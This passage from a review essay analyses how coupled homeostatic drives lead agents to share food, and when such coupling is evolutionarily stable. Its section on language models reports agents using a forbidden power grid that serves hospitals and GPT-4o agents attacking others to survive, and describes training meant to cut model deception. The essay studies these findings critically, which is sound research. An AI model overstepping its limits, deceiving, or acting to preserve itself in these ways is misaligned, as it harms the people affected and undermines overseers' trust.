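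The limit harms a Partner with unusually large needs much more. If illness raised the Partner's chance of becoming hungry at each step from one in ten to one in two, it would be hungry on 33% of steps without a limit and on 53% with the four-step limit. The Possessor could waive the limit whenever an inspection confirmed the need. If an inspection missed a real need, the Partner would then only have to wait for its next ration, whereas it could starve if the Possessor gave food only after inspection.

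## Scarcity, competition and larger groups

A coupled helper can still fail an honest partner if food is scarce or too far away. Sanyal tested this in the corridor, where the helper must fetch food from one end and carry it to its partner at the other. The test combined five coupling weights (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) with three metabolic loads. The load changed how much energy the agents lost at rest and in movement, and how much they gained from food.

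The helper delivered food at every weight from 0.25 upward at low load, but delivered none at any weight at medium or high load. Helping also took more energy from the helper, whose largest loss rose sharply at a weight of 1.

### Unwilling or too late

A helper may deliver nothing because its own need outweighs its partner's or because it cannot arrive in time. A larger coupling weight could overcome the first problem but not the second.

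Sanyal's other figures suggest that under medium and high load, the partner usually ran out of energy before food could reach it. In the main corridor test, the average energy of whichever agent was worse off was 0.15 of the set point without coupling and 0.33 with it. That average stayed near 0.038 under medium load and 0.024 under high load, whatever the coupling weight. An unfed partner in the main test loses about 0.01 units of energy per step, which implies that it started at about 0.20. If it also started there in the other runs and declined steadily, these averages mean that its energy reached zero within about six steps at medium load and four at high load. In the main test, the food arrived at step nine.

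This estimate assumes that the partner was the worse-off agent throughout. A direct test would start the helper next to its partner and already holding food. If the helper then passed the food under high load, distance was the problem.

A similar limit follows from the published rules of Yoshida and Man's grid. The Possessor needs 12 steps to feed both agents once, and a meal lasts each agent 33 steps at the normal rate of energy loss. If both agents lost energy more than about 2.8 times as fast, the Possessor could not sustain them both, and the coupling weight would affect only which of them starved first.

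### The same gap in a famine

Scarcity can also make a helper less willing, even though its coupling weight stays the same. Suppose the Partner's energy is always 0.2 below the Possessor's, and a meal is worth 0.1. With a squared drive and the usual reward scale of 100, a Possessor that looks one step ahead, and already has the food beside its Partner, faces these choices:

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | Possessor's gain from eating | Partner's gain from the meal | Passing is better when |
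|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.3 | 1 | 5 | *w* > 0.20 |
| −0.3 | −0.5 | 5 | 9 | *w* > 0.56 |
| −0.5 | −0.7 | 9 | 13 | *w* > 0.69 |
| −0.7 | −0.9 | 13 | 17 | *w* > 0.76 |

At Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, the Possessor passes the meal only in the first row. As both agents get hungrier, the same gap between them becomes smaller relative to their total need, and the threshold weight rises towards 1. A Possessor that planned further ahead might still feed a Partner close to death.

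### Sharing a food supply

Competition gets worse as a group grows, even when the food per agent would be enough with careful harvesting. In the apple orchard used by Willis and colleagues, selfish learners kept the trees productive in groups of two to four, but stripped them in groups of five to seven. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole apple, while the entire group shares the loss of future growth.

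Coupling makes the agent count more of that loss. If the loss falls equally on $N$ agents, a selfish agent counts $1/N$ of it, and a coupled agent counts

$$\frac{1+w(N-1)}{N}.$$

When seven agents share a loss equally, a selfish agent counts 14% of it, and an agent that gives each of the others a weight of 0.5 counts 57%. A set point also helps, because a full agent has no reason to keep eating. Homeostatic agents would therefore have less reason to strip an orchard that could feed them all, but they could still strip one that grew too slowly.

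*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tests several of these problems separately in small grid worlds. In the sustainability test, food grows back more slowly when little is left. An agent moving at random scored 9.0, while an agent following hand-written rules for finding food scored 0.6, because the random agent took longer to find the food, which gave it time to spread. The test has no penalty for overeating, so it does not show whether a set point would protect the supply.

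The food-sharing test has two agents and one food tile, which never runs out but can feed only one agent at a time. An agent earns a cooperation point whenever the other eats, and loses points when it is itself short of food:

| Agent | Score, layout changes | Score, layout fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 41.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.4 | Not tested |
| Best reinforcement learner | −81.8 | −3.6 |
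| Random actions | −87.5 | −87.6 |

With changing layouts, the learners also scored about −91 in a test where a single agent only had to keep its own food level within limits, while simple rules scored 8.2, so their failure to share does not show that they were unwilling to. GPT-4o-mini did no better than the learners on that test, so its success at sharing did not depend on good self-regulation. However, GPT-4o-mini had only one test run per task.

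The agents are not coupled, since the cooperation point is the same whether the other agent is starving or full. The scores also give reason to doubt that coupling would work here, because an agent that cannot regulate one body is unlikely to regulate two. Pihlakas also found that some learners did well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%, a pattern that can be missed when results are averaged.

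### Language models with limited energy

The larger populations in recent work are mostly language models without coupled drives. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed up to 60 of them on a grid where they could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill one another for energy. The prompt described these actions but gave no goal. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly reproduced and shared little.

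In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to get more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83%. Sharing could not save both agents, since it only moved energy between them. When the researchers described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition.

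Masumori and Ikegami interpret the behaviour as a survival instinct acquired in training. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that researchers studying human-like failings in language models often overinterpret behaviour, partly because they rely on fragile datasets and run too few causal tests. The same caution should apply to this result, because mentioning a game changes it so much.

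In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave four copies of a model a shared battery and 13 turns to survive. The agents could also transfer power to one another or tap a forbidden grid that supplied hospitals and homes. Each agent received information about the others' states, which this report calls cognitive empathy. Across 11 models, the agents transferred almost no power. In the scarcest condition, all four could have survived without transfers by drawing 2.5 units each from the battery, but they did not divide it that way. Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the models used the forbidden grid. Qwen-2.5-72B's use rose from about 20 times per simulation to 31.

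Mohammadi and Yavari then added two internal variables, representing guilt and satisfaction, to two of the worst-behaved models. Guilt rose when an agent tapped the grid, and satisfaction rose when it transferred power or joined other agents at a discussion table. When a variable was high, the agent's next prompt included a message about it, such as that the agent felt guilty and had an impulse to put things right. Under scarcity, Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the grid fell from 0.69 to 0.15 times per agent per turn.

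These variables respond to the agent's own conduct and not to another agent's empty battery, so this is not homeostatic coupling. It is also unclear how much the changing state added to the effect of the words alone. Qwen used the grid 6.9 times with the variables and 20.8 times with similar instructions in its prompt from the start. For Gemini, however, the figures were 8.2 and 8.5.

*TerraLingua* (2026) places language-model agents in a world where they spend energy, eat food and leave objects for others to find. Some agents offer energy to any neighbour that needs it. Each agent perceives only its surroundings, so if the agents were homeostatically coupled, each would respond only to hungry agents nearby, however large the population.

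### One agent's share of a group's needs

Yoshida and Man, and Sanyal, tested coupling only in pairs. The next two results follow from the coupling formula, but no experiment has yet tested them in larger groups.

The first assumes that each agent adds the others' basic drives to its own, as in Yoshida and Man's formula:

$$D_i^{\text{coupled}} = D_i + w\sum_{j\neq i} D_j.$$

If all $N$ agents are equally hungry, the agent's own need makes up

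$$\frac{1}{1+w(N-1)}$$

of its coupled drive. At a weight of 0.5, this is two thirds for two agents and one sixth for eleven.

The smaller share doesn't change how the agent chooses between eating a meal and giving it to a particular partner, because it still compares its own gain with *w* times that partner's gain, and the other nine partners cancel out. In a larger group, though, some partner is more often hungry enough to come first. Suppose a helper always has a partner at −0.9 within reach. At a weight of 0.5, it will keep giving meals away until its own energy has fallen to about −0.48, and then feed itself. Above a weight of about 0.76, it would let itself fall below −0.7, the level at which agents in Yoshida and Man's field can no longer move.

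The share matters directly when one action affects everybody. At a weight of 0.5, an action that raises the helper's own drive by 1 is worthwhile if it lowers each of ten partners' drives by more than 0.2. With only one partner, it would have to lower that partner's drive by more than 2, which is twice the drive of a starving agent in the grid. An agent might therefore sacrifice itself for ten partners even if it would never do so for one.

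In larger groups, the helper can also run out of time. In the grid, one Possessor could sustain at most three stranded Partners, because three ten-step deliveries and its own two-step meal take 32 of the 33 steps between meals. With a fourth Partner, an agent would eventually die, even if the Possessor weighted every need equally.

More helpers would ease the shortage of time but create a coordination problem. A coupled helper gets the same relief whoever delivers the meal, so it does better if another helper makes the trip. The partner starves if they all wait, but if ten helpers each bring a meal of 0.1 to a partner at −0.5, they raise it to 0.5, which is as far from its set point as before.

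### Distress that feeds on itself

The second derivation assumes that agents couple to each other's *coupled* drives. One agent's distress then includes its partner's distress, which already includes some of the first agent's:

$$H_i = D_i + w\sum_{j\neq i} H_j,$$

where $H_i$ is agent $i$'s total distress. If every agent has the same basic drive, $D$, the total settles at

$$H = \frac{D}{1-w(N-1)},$$

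provided that $w(N-1)$ is below 1. Two agents at a weight of 0.5 each reach twice their basic drive. With three agents, $w(N-1)$ is exactly 1. If each starts with a distress of 1 and they update in rounds, they go to 2, then 3, then 4, and never settle. With eleven agents at the same weight, each round multiplies the previous increase by five.

| Agents | Own share at *w* = 0.5, basic drives only | Coupled drives stay finite when |
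|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | *w* < 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | *w* < 0.5 |
| 7 | 1/4 | *w* < 0.17 |
| 11 | 1/6 | *w* < 0.1 |
| 101 | 1/51 | *w* < 0.01 |

In practice a program would cap the numbers at some maximum to prevent a crash. Every agent would then stay at the maximum, and feeding one would not reduce any agent's distress. Since reward is a reduction in drive, the agents would have no reason to help.

*The pursuit of happiness* (Princepe, Mazzarisi and colleagues, 2025) sets a matching condition in a mathematical model of people whose happiness depends on the happiness of others. The absolute values of each person's weights on the others must add up to less than 1. The model has the same loops, in which one person's concern for another eventually returns to the first.

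Yoshida and Man's agents avoid these loops because they couple to the partner's own energy deficit. A robot that read distress from faces might not avoid them, since a face can show sympathy as well as hunger. In the rescue model by Feng and colleagues, the agent does not turn red when it sees another agent in pain, which guards against such loops.

### Averages, bonds and caps

The simplest way to control the total weight is to divide it among the partners, so that each counts for $w/(N-1)$. The agent's own share then stays at two thirds for a total weight of 0.5, and distress stays finite in a group of any size. But each partner counts for less as the group grows, and with ten partners each has a weight of 0.05. In the food-sharing task, a Possessor that looks one step ahead needs a weight above 0.1 to feed a hungry Partner, so it would not feed any of the ten if they became hungry one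 at a time.

Converted to *w*, Willis and colleagues' results for seven-player games give a necessary weight of between 0.33 and 0.50 on each partner. This is above the limit of 0.17 for agents that couple to each other's coupled drives. The comparison is rough because those games have fixed rewards instead of drives, but it suggests that a designer of larger groups should couple agents to basic needs only.

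Selective bonds couple each agent to only a few partners, so each weight can stay large. If every agent has three bonds, distress stays finite at any weight below one third, however large the population. However, selective bonds also lead to favouritism, because a stranger without a bond can starve while a nearby helper feeds a slightly hungry friend. A small weight for strangers reduces this problem. Suppose a friend has a weight of 0.5 and an energy of −0.2, so that feeding it gives the helper 1.5 points. If strangers have a weight of 0.1, feeding one at −0.7 gives 1.3 points and feeding one at −0.9 gives 1.7, so the helper chooses the stranger only when the stranger is close to starving.

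Letting agents choose their own bonds could make the favouritism worse. In the model by Princepe and colleagues, people adjust their weights to increase their own happiness. They come to care more about those who are happier than they are, and the richest tend to care about nobody. Spite appears only in poor conditions, where people direct it at the worst-off. A robot that chose its bonds this way would neglect the patients who most needed it.

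A cap on the total distress from others has a different flaw, because the helper gets no reward for a meal that leaves the total above the cap. Suppose ten partners are at −0.5, which adds 1.25 to the helper's drive at a weight of 0.5, and the program caps this contribution at 1. One meal lowers the uncapped contribution by only 0.045, to about 1.2, so the helper gets no reward for the first five meals.

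Counting only the worst-off partner avoids both the cap and the dilution, because distress stays finite at any weight below 1 and a large group does not reduce the priority of the neediest member. But if the helper could not relieve that partner's need, it would attend to that partner indefinitely and get no reward for feeding anyone else. A hospital robot whose worst-off patient was incurable, for example, would have no reason to help the rest of the ward.

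### Self-other overlap in language models

No published experiment seems to have coupled a capable language model to another agent's regulated need. In the nearest test, *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to process statements about themselves and about others more similarly. They were inspired by findings that unusually altruistic people show more overlap between the brain's responses to their own pain and to others' pain.

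The training uses pairs of prompts. In one, the model wants to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a character called Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The training reduces

$$\text{mean}\big[(A_{\text{self}}-A_{\text{other}})^2\big],$$

where $A_{\text{self}}$ and $A_{\text{other}}$ are the activations that the two prompts produce at one layer of the network. In the test, the model and Bob both want a valuable object, and Bob asks where it is. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap object counts as deception:

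| Model | Deceptive before | Deceptive after | After, in a treasure hunt | After, in an escape room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 74% | 17% | 99.7% | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9% | 0% | 7% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 3% | 0% | 0.5% |

Asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. The training worked in the new situations for the two larger models, but it hardly worked for the smallest model in the treasure hunt. The larger models' general performance fell slightly. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception in a simulation where one agent could lure another into a trap.

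Part of this has a simpler explanation. A model that suggests a room to itself will name the one with the valuable object, which is also the honest answer to Bob, so the training may have taught the models to name that room whoever asks. Vaiana defended the method to critics online, saying that the paper tests whether overlap training can remove deception in this setting, not whether it beats other methods. The models kept some distinction between themselves and Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, the smaller models could always say where Bob thought it was, and the largest could do so 95% of the time.

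Even if the training produces general honesty, it works differently from coupling. The models have no energy level, set point or drive, and Bob has no need that they could relieve. A model could therefore tell Bob honestly where the food is without having any reason to bring it to him. Overlap training also makes the representations of self and other more alike, whereas a coupled helper has to keep them distinct to compare its own hunger with its partner's and decide who should eat.

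## Coupling weight and evolutionary stability

A designer can give an agent any coupling weight, and the agent will keep it. In a population that reproduces, the typical weight can change over generations because some weights lead agents to leave more copies of themselves. A weight is *evolutionarily stable* if, when nearly every agent has it, rare agents with a different weight leave fewer copies than the majority. Biologists study the same problem in animals, where a tendency to help can last even though it harms the helper.

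### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that such a tendency spreads when

$$rb > c.$$

Here $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is their relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so helping between them spreads if the recipient gains more than twice what the helper loses. A sibling is likely to carry the same genes for helping, so the sibling's extra offspring can add more copies of those genes than are lost with the helper's missing offspring.

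A coupled agent that looks one step ahead helps when $wb > c$, with $b$ and $c$ measured in drive. In the food-sharing task, a full Possessor with a hungry Partner therefore helps at any weight above 0.1, as calculated earlier.

The two conditions have a similar form, but the weight $w$ is a motive inside one agent that determines what it does with a meal, while relatedness $r$ is a property of a population. *The inclusive fitness controversy* defines all three terms of Hamilton's rule as population statistics and notes that $r$ can be positive without ordinary kinship. An agent with a weight of 0.5 will help strangers even where $r$ is zero, but such agents will become rarer over the generations.

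Drives and reproduction are also measured in different units. A meal can end an agent's hunger without adding to its offspring, so a weight that suits the agents' drives may not suit their reproduction.

### Coupled agents among uncoupled ones

Take a large population in which half the agents have a coupling weight of 0.5 and half have none. Every agent has two meetings. In one, it is full, holds a meal and faces a hungry partner. In the other, the roles are reversed. As in the food-sharing task, passing the meal raises the giver's expected drive by 0.29 and lowers the recipient's by 2.94. Coupled agents always pass, and uncoupled agents never do. Assume that agents with lower drives leave more copies. The table shows how much each kind's total drive falls, on average, compared with a population where nobody shares:

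| Chance of meeting one's own kind | Coupled agents | Uncoupled agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 1.18 | 1.47 |
| 55% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 80% | 2.06 | 0.59 |

When agents meet at random, coupled and uncoupled agents receive food equally often, but only the coupled agents give any away, so they finish 0.29 behind. The gap is the same whether coupled agents make up 1% or 99% of the population, so they eventually disappear. Each agent then gains nothing, whereas each would have gained 2.65 if all of them had shared.

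When agents mostly meet their own kind, coupled agents receive food four times as often as uncoupled ones. Relatedness here is a coupled agent's chance of meeting a coupled partner minus an uncoupled agent's chance. It is 0.1 in the middle row, the break-even point in Hamilton's rule, and 0.6 in the last row. Agents can be related in this sense without common ancestors, as long as they tend to meet their own kind.

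Weights of 0.2 and 0.9 would do equally well here, because both lead to the same action. The exact weight matters when costs and benefits vary from one meeting to the next. If relatedness $r$ is 0.25, an agent with a weight of 0.5 also helps when the cost is between a quarter and a half of the benefit, and each of those acts makes its kind rarer. An agent with a weight of 0.1 misses chances to help that would have made its kind more common. The best weight is therefore $r$, provided one agent's weight does not change how the others behave.

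### Robots that evolved to share

Biologists can rarely measure the costs and benefits of helping in real animals. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, set them in simulated robots. In each trial, eight small wheeled robots had a minute to push eight food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward of $c$ or give it up, in which case the other seven shared a reward of $b$. Thirty-three genes set the connections of each robot's neural network, which controlled its wheels and whether it shared.

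Waibel and colleagues created relatedness by cloning. For a relatedness of 0.75, seven of the eight robots in a group were clones of one another, so two members picked at random had a 75% chance of being identical. Each population had 200 groups, and robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit, and ran 20 populations of each combination for 500 generations.

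Sharing became common wherever $r$ was greater than $c/b$ and rare wherever it was smaller. Where the two were equal, the average rate of sharing stayed close to its starting value of one half, and populations differed from one another about ten times as much as in the other treatments. One would expect this if selection favoured neither behaviour and the rate of sharing in each population changed by chance.

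The results were partly bound to agree with the rule, because the experimenters made costs and benefits additive, as the rule assumes. The robots' genes fit its assumptions less well. More than 40% of the mutations tested changed a robot's foraging by over a quarter, and in nearly 60% of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. Theorists had warned that either large effects or interactions between genes might make the rule fail, but it held despite both.

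These robots had nothing like a coupled drive. They could not recognise relatives, remember partners or detect another robot's need. Selection produced sharing by adjusting one output of their network. Hamilton's rule therefore predicts when help will last, whatever mechanism produces it.

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports a similar contrast in robots that worked in pairs and had no memory. Helping rose to a high rate in all ten populations where partners were clones. In all ten where partners were unrelated, the robots evolved to avoid helping, and its rate ended up below the rate at which robots helped by accident when they could not see each other.

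### When the stable weight differs from relatedness

An agent's weight can also affect how its partner behaves. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives the example of two people who fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort $x$ and the other $y$, the first person's success is

$$(10 - y/2)\,x - x^2.$$

Two selfish people each settle on a fishing effort of 4 and earn 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, with a weight of −0.5 on the other's success, and the other knows it, the spiteful one raises their effort to 4.52 and the selfish one cuts back to 3.87 because fishing now yields less. The spiteful one then earns 16.02 and the selfish one 14.98. Spite can therefore invade a population of selfish people, although the gain here is only 0.02.

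The stable weight between unrelated partners becomes positive when effort by one makes the other's effort more valuable, as when two robots can lift a crate only together. A caring partner works harder, which makes it worthwhile for the other to work harder too. If the term $-y/2$ in the formula becomes $+ky$, the stable weight is $k/(2-k)$. This is −0.2 in the lake, where $k$ is −0.5, and one third when $k$ is 0.5.

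Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, extend the argument to relatives. Their results, as Alger restates them, are:

| Effect of one partner's effort on the return to the other's | Example | Stable weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | Fishing in one lake | Below $r$ |
| None | The meetings in the example above | Equal to $r$ |
| Raises it | Hunting whales together | Above $r$ |

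Help can lower the return to effort. Alger and Weibull (2009), in *Kinship, Incentives and Evolution*, modelled two siblings who choose how hard to work and then share the results. The stable weight would be one half if their efforts were fixed, but it is lower when they can choose, because a less caring sibling works less and relies on the other's generosity. In most of the simulations, harsh conditions lower it further. Work is then more of a burden, so a selfish sibling saves more effort by slacking, and it risks less because the other sibling is working harder.

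A squared drive creates the same temptation. Suppose a helper with a weight of 0.5 can divide food as finely as it likes, and its partner is already hungry enough to receive some. For every unit of food the partner fails to collect, the helper gives it an extra $w/(1+w)$, or one third of a unit, so the partner loses only two thirds of a unit. Over many generations, partners that could forage for themselves might evolve to forage less, and the stable weight would then be below $r$.

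### Hidden motives

The results for the lake and the siblings assume that partners can observe each other's motives, perhaps because they have lived together for years. A spiteful fisher gains only because the other fisher knows about the spite and backs off. Alger reports that selection leads back to plain self-interest when unrelated partners cannot observe each other's motives.

Among relatives with hidden motives, the most robust preference is one that Alger and Weibull call *Homo moralis*. Such an individual chooses $x$ to maximise

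$$(1-\kappa)\,F(x,y) + \kappa\,F(x,x),$$

where $F(x,y)$ is its own success when it does $x$ and its partner does $y$. The second term asks how well it would do if its partner acted the same way. The weight on this term, $\kappa$, is stable when it equals relatedness.

In the earlier food-sharing example, *Homo moralis* would pass the meal when $\kappa$ is above 0.1, the same threshold as for a coupled agent. It loses 0.29 units by passing the meal, but would receive one worth 2.94 if everyone passed.

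The two motives can lead to different choices in the Stag Hunt. Suppose a hare is worth 1 and a jointly hunted stag is worth 3 to each hunter. In a population of coupled agents with a weight of 0.5, everyone may go on hunting hares, because an agent that switches to stag alone loses its hare and doesn't help its partner. *Homo moralis* with $\kappa = 0.5$ always hunts stag, because that is what it would want everyone to do.

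As Alger points out, *Homo moralis* does not react to information about how well its partner is doing, so it is not coupled to anybody. Where motives are hidden, selection may therefore produce agents that help reliably even though a partner's hunger does not disturb them.

### A stake in the partner's survival

Unrelated animals can have a direct interest in keeping each other alive. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) defines *fitness interdependence* as the degree to which organisms influence each other's success in replicating their genes. It exists between relatives, mates with shared offspring, soldiers in the same unit, and Maasai herders who give livestock to partners in need. The account draws on the biologist Gilbert Roberts's 2005 "stakeholder" model.

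If each unit of a partner's success eventually adds $s$ units to the helper's own, helping benefits the helper when $sb > c$. The stake $s$ replaces relatedness, so the helper does not need to share genes with its partner.

In Yoshida and Man's food-sharing task, the Possessor has a large stake of this kind, because the run ends for both agents if the Partner starves. The homeostatic reward does not reflect that stake. But if an experimenter bred Possessors for longer runs, the selfish ones would soon die out, and any inherited motive that made them share, including a coupled drive, could spread even if the agents were unrelated.

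Agents may misjudge such a stake. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that false signs of interdependence, such as calling strangers "brother" or putting recruits through extreme rituals, can lead people to sacrifice themselves for others who have no real stake in them. They also ask whether cooperation can survive when partners cannot leave, since this may make exploitation more rewarding.

An organism can even have a stake in the welfare of another species. Hare, Blossey and Reeve (2018), in *Value of species and the evolution of conservation ethics*, derive a rule for helping other species that has the same structure as Hamilton's rule, but in which the helper benefits from what the other species does for it. Robots and people share no genes, so this kind of rule fits them better than one based on kinship.

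### Meeting again and choosing partners

In a long series of meetings, a helper can gain because its partner responds. Van Cleve and Akçay (2012), in *Pathways to social evolution*, give each player a preferred action, helping or not helping, and a probability $\rho$ of copying the partner's last move instead. Without relatedness, helping spreads when $b/c > 1/\rho$. With both, the condition is

$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1+r\rho}{r+\rho}.$$

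If $r$ is 0.25 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the benefit must be more than 1.5 times the cost. Relatedness alone would require a ratio above 4, and copying alone a ratio above 2.

These conditions assume that helpers copy as well. Suppose instead that helpers always help, as an agent with a high fixed weight might, while the others copy half the time. If the two kinds meet at random and the benefit is three times the cost, Van Cleve and Akçay's formulas imply that helpers spread when they are rare but stop at half the population. Beyond that point, the others meet so many unconditional helpers that they do better by accepting help without giving it. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, planning several rounds ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner that copied the agent's last move, and slightly reduced it when the agent expected little reciprocity.

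Concern for others can itself make an agent responsive to how a partner treats it. Akçay, Van Cleve and colleagues (2009), in *A theory for the evolution of other-regard integrating proximate and ultimate perspectives*, found that a motive to increase a partner's payoff can be evolutionarily stable without kinship or special group structure. One of the objectives they studied multiplies an individual's own payoff by a power of its partner's. When the partner gives the individual something, the individual becomes richer and the partner poorer, so giving something back raises the individual's objective more than it would have before. Two agents with squared, coupled drives would respond similarly, because the one that has just eaten needs the next meal less and the one that gave the food needs it more.

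Agents that can choose their partners have another way to avoid exploitation. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) models a population in which any two agents may leave their partners for each other if both would do better. Selfish agents can get stuck in wasteful behaviour. Agents with a weight of 1, which care equally about both payoffs, avoid the waste but may accept an unfair share. For every intermediate weight, there is some game in which a rival type does better.

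Two more complicated preferences succeed. Agents with the first preference maximise the pair's total payoff, and only then their own share of it. Agents with the second, whom Wang and Wu call *parochial*, value only interactions with their own type and maximise the total payoff in those. When agents cannot observe each other's types, only the parochial preference keeps its advantage in general, because its holders have nothing to gain from other types and so end up paired with one another.

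### Machines with a fixed weight

Ordinary training does not change a robot's coupling weight, however badly the robot fares. Hamilton's rule therefore does not limit how heavily a single robot can weight its patient's welfare. A designer could set the weight to 5, and the robot would keep that weight for as long as it operated, though it might fail early if it neglected its own battery.

Selection acts on the coupling weight again when someone keeps some machines and discards others by a score that the weight affects. Suppose a developer builds a hundred robots with different coupling weights and copies the ten that score best. The average weight will probably fall if the score is each robot's own battery level, but if the score is the health of the robot's patients, it should rise until the robots become too run-down to help. Scoring whole teams of robots has the same effect as full relatedness,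 because help then counts in full whichever teammate receives it. No published experiment seems to have let the weight of a homeostatically coupled agent evolve under any of these scores.

Buyers can also exert selection pressure. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites Hendrycks's argument that AI with fewer moral constraints may win out, since it can behave well when that is useful and still take other profitable actions. It also cites a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines copy themselves and self-promoting AI spreads at the expense of useful work.

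In Ao and Wu's model, people choose an AI agent to play a prisoner's dilemma for them. Some people are selfish, and others are willing to cooperate if they expect cooperation in return. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect, and each side can see which kind the other has chosen. The payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and cooperative people get a bonus of 3 from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. A moral AI lets them commit to cooperating even when they make up less than half.

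The commitment also makes them easy to exploit. Selfish people keep the option to defect, earn more, and become more common. Eventually too few cooperative people remain to make the moral AI worth choosing, and nobody uses it, even though its constraint hasn't changed. Ao and Wu find that letting users refuse to deal with an unconstrained AI can stop this decline, though not in every equilibrium. A moral AI that occasionally fails to enforce its constraint can make matters worse, because it stays attractive for longer while selection continues against the people who use it.

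Machines also come in identical copies, a form of relatedness that is rare among animals. If robots of one design work mostly alongside their own copies, coupling between the copies can help that design spread. Coupling to people lacks this support, and it lasts under selection only if their welfare affects which designs stay in use, for example because hospitals stop buying robots whose patients do badly. If the robots could also choose whom to work with, Wang and Wu's result suggests a worse outcome, in which the successful machines are coupled to one another but not to their patients.
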